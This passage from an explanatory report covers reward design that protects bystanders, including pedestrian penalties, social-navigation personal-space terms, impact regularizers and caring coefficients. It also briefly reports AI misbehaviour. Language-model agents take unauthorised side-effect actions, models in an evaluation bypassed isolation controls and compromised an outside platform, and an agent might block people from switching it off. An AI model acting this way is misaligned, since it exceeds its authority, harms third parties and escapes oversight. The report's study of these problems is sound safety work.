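| A penalty can detect the harm | Yes, because the simulator checks for contact | No, because no term measures waiting time |
| Protecting the person costs the agent little | Usually, because passing behind takes little time | Not always, because a full stop can take several seconds |

Tartu's reward penalised running a red light, but the simulator did not detect the violation when cars used the oncoming lane to bypass the light. This is why detection needs its own row in the table.

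The conditions fit the crosswalk results, but results from two kinds of scene can't show that each condition is necessary, and nobody has varied the conditions separately. If the collision penalty that Sisask and colleagues used doesn't cover pedestrians, the policy's caution toward pedestrians carried over from its caution toward vehicles, and designers shouldn't count on caution carrying over like this in another agent.

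### Robots that move among people

Social navigation is the study of robots that travel through crowds, for example in hospitals and airports. For these robots, avoiding contact usually meets all four conditions. Hitting someone lowers the robot's reward, people cross its path throughout training, the simulator detects contact, and a small detour can prevent it. Keeping a comfortable distance does not meet all four when the reward penalizes only collisions, because a robot can pass 10 centimetres from someone's shoulder without losing any reward.

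Few researchers in this field rely on a collision penalty alone. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, reports that every study it covers also penalises the robot for getting uncomfortably close to people.

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, measured the effect of adding such a term. They trained robots among 15 simulated people who moved according to ORCA, the collision-avoidance method also used for TerraZero's crosswalk pedestrians. The basic reward was +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and a small amount at each step for getting closer to the goal. They then added a term for personal space, based on Edward Hall's theory of how people use distance, and kept the rest of the reward the same.

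They trained two network designs, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, three times with each reward. In one test scene, people start on a circle and walk to the opposite side. In the other, people and the robot share a corridor. The table shows each result for the basic reward first, then with the personal-space term.

| Scene | Network | Runs with a collision | Average closest distance | Time within 0.45 m of someone | Change in travel time |
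|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | AttnGraph | 13% → 12% | 0.48 → 0.65 m | 11.1% → 6.6% | +4% |
| Circle | MultiSoc | 11% → 10% | 0.48 → 0.58 m | 12.5% → 9.2% | +9% |
| Corridor | AttnGraph | 27% → 23% | 0.16 → 0.67 m | 10.9% → 5.5% | +8% |
| Corridor | MultiSoc | 38% → 20% | 0.19 → 0.71 m | 10.1% → 8.2% | +17% |

The added term made robots keep further away in all four comparisons. Its effect on collisions was clearest in the corridor. In the circle, the collision rate changed by one percentage point, which is no larger than the variation between training runs. The distance figures probably understate the difference between the two rewards because they leave out runs that ended in a collision, which were more common with the basic reward.

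Other courtesy terms gave mixed results. A term that penalised approaching people at high relative speed cut collisions in the corridor from 38% to 19% with MultiSoc, but raised them from 27% to 37% with AttnGraph. A simpler distance term raised collisions in three of the four comparisons, though some of these increases were small compared with the variation between runs. A designer who adds a term for comfort therefore needs to measure collisions again.

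The personal-space term is

reward = −15(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁),

where Cₜ measures how far the robot intrudes on the personal space of the people around it at step t. Moving closer to someone subtracts reward, and moving away gives it back. If the robot passes the person and carries on, the two amounts nearly cancel. If it hits the person, the run ends and the robot never gets the reward back, so the term may act partly as an extra collision penalty. Soualhi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the frequent feedback that the term provides about distance.

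These results come only from simulation, and no real person judged whether the robots were comfortable to be near. Soualhi and colleagues plan a study of human preferences.

Other recent rewards penalize closeness differently. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also subtracts a small amount for every step the robot is within 20 centimetres of someone. A robot that spends one second 10 centimetres from a person loses 0.05 points, the same as for hitting an obstacle.

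*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses a reward that penalises an "active" collision with a pedestrian more than any other failure, and a "passive" collision less than running out of time. If "passive" means that the person walks into the robot, a robot running late could lose less reward by standing in someone's way than by running out of time.

### General penalties for side effects

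Designers can add a reward term for personal space only if they think of it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe the general problem as avoiding negative side effects, meaning harm to things the objective leaves out. A designer who foresees that a robot might knock over a vase can penalise that, but may be unable to list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. They argue that side effects are likely to be harmful on average because they disturb an environment that may reflect what people want.

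Attainable utility preservation puts this suggestion into a formula. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of random extra goals and penalised actions that changed how well it could pursue them:

reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the discounted reward the agent could expect from extra goal i after that action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose doing nothing leaves three extra goals worth 10 points each, and an action changes them to 10, 7 and 12. The changes add up to 5, and the goals were worth 30 in total, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 5/30, or about 0.11. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that prevents people from switching it off gains options it shouldn't have.

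In one test, an agent earned a point for reaching a goal in a small grid where a person paced back and forth. With only this reward, the agent went straight to the goal and bumped into the person. With the penalty added, it reached the goal without touching the person, although no reward term referred to people. In this grid, contact removed the person permanently, which probably changed the value of many of the random goals.

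The method doesn't require knowledge of what other people want, but it needs a definition of doing nothing, which is awkward for a moving car. If doing nothing means holding the current speed, a car that keeps going and hits a pedestrian incurs no penalty, while braking could incur one. A designer would need a safer default, such as gentle braking. The penalty would probably also do little for a person at the kerb, because making that person wait four seconds barely changes the car's own options.

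*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to a more complicated simulated world. It warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty, and that the penalty may reduce performance on the main task, which could tempt them to cut corners. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed this line of work and concluded that important challenges remained.

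One difficulty is choosing λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent runs and provides formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees still depend on how the designer scores a violation.

### Giving the agent a share in other people's rewards

An agent's own options are an indirect guide to anyone else's welfare. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead made the agent's reward depend on how others fare. In one version, the agent receives a bonus when it finishes, based on how much reward others can still earn from the state it leaves behind. This directly rewards it for preserving their ability to act. When two agents act at the same time, the reward is

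r = r₁ + α × E[r₂],

where r₁ is the agent's own reward, E[r₂] is the expected reward of the other agent, and α is a "caring coefficient".

The researchers tested this in a grid where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules.

| Caring coefficient α | What the first agent does | Its own total | The other agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
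| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90. If it also lets the other agent go first, it loses a further 8 points and saves the other agent 8, so α has to exceed 1. A small α is enough when the agent gives up few points to prevent a large harm.

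The method needs an estimate of what other people want, expressed as a set of possible rewards, each with a probability. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain a realistic estimate, and they note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. The choice of α matters when people's interests conflict. In one example, an agent with a high α for a garden's owner built a fence that forced a third agent to take a longer route.

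*SINRL* (2025) uses a similar reward for robot navigation. The robot incurs a penalty for each nearby person if it enters their personal space or moves at a very different velocity from theirs, and the reward averages these penalties across everyone nearby. With equal weights, disturbing one person in a group of ten therefore counts a tenth as much as disturbing the same person when no one else is nearby. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) penalises the agent only for making a situation worse than it would have been had the agent done nothing, so the agent is not penalised for improving it.

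Helping one person can still harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment, measured as the mutual information between the user's actions and later states of the world. The assistants moved boxes around small grids that the user shared with a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the experiment, the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than a reference assistant did.

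The rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even within the same layout. More capable assistants did not always cause more harm. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues argue that attainable utility preservation can miss this kind of harm because it measures the agent's own ability to reach goals, not how much the bystander's actions matter.

### Software agents

A software agent that sends messages or edits files can harm people who have no part in its task, often without lowering its task score. For example, if an agent writing a report emails the wrong person, the report is no less complete.

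*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven language models attempted each task, and 15.2% of the runs included a side effect that the user had not authorised. The rate was 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous and averaged 8.4% on the other tasks. The rate also differed by a factor of 4.7 between models with comparable success rates, so a high success rate does not reliably indicate how much harm a model causes along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls completing a task while causing harm "harmful success" and notes that the completed task may reassure users so that they miss the damage.

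Even when the affected party notices the harm, those who could penalise the agent may never learn of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't identify the account behind it. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, liability can make somebody pay for such harm only if the harm can be traced to them.

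OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a serious case of harm to an outside party, in which the company's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This evidence does not show what the models' training rewarded.

### Where the comparison with driving is weak

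In driving, the person at risk is usually on the road ahead, so hitting them can also end the car's journey. A software agent can often harm people and still finish its task, and it may get no sign that those people exist.

Contact is also easy to define. A simulator can check whether two shapes overlap, but whether an email causes harm depends on what it contains and who was supposed to receive it. Traffic law sets who goes first at a crosswalk, while no comparable rule sets how close a robot may pass to someone in a corridor.

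A self-play driving policy starts with no knowledge of pedestrians, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, including many examples of people considering others. A gap in the reward is therefore a weaker guide to how a language model will behave.

### A procedure for reward designers

The four conditions suggest some checks that a designer can make before training and repeat afterwards.

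1. List everyone the agent could harm or delay, including people who never interact with it. Start from the place where it will work, because the simulator may leave some of them out.
2. Find out which of them the penalties cover. Cause each harm deliberately in the simulator and read the reward.
3. Estimate what protecting each person would cost the agent. As in the waiting inequality, a penalty works only if its expected size exceeds that cost.
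4. Test the agent's behaviour around everyone the penalties don't cover, and around anyone who is expensive to protect, using matched scenes with and without the person.

The table applies these checks to an imaginary hospital delivery robot with Soualhi and colleagues' basic reward.

| Person affected | Does the penalty cover the harm? | Cost of protecting them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor walking across the robot's path | Yes, through contact | A second or two | Count collisions |
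| Patient standing by the wall | No, if the robot passes without contact | A slight detour | Record the closest distance |
| Nurse at a narrow doorway | No | Several seconds | Compare her walking time with and without the robot |
| Person who has fallen on the floor | Only if the simulator includes people lying down | A detour or a long stop | Place a person on the floor in a simulated corridor |
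| Visitor waiting for the lift | No | Perhaps a minute, until the lift returns | Record how long people wait |

For the patient by the wall, a modest personal-space term is enough, because a slight detour barely delays the robot. The term still has to be weighted carefully. Soualhi and colleagues found that when theirs was too strong, robots avoided gaps they could have used and reached their goals less often. The visitor at the lift is a harder case, because a penalty large enough to justify a minute's wait could keep the robot in the lobby all day. A fixed rule about who boards first may work better.
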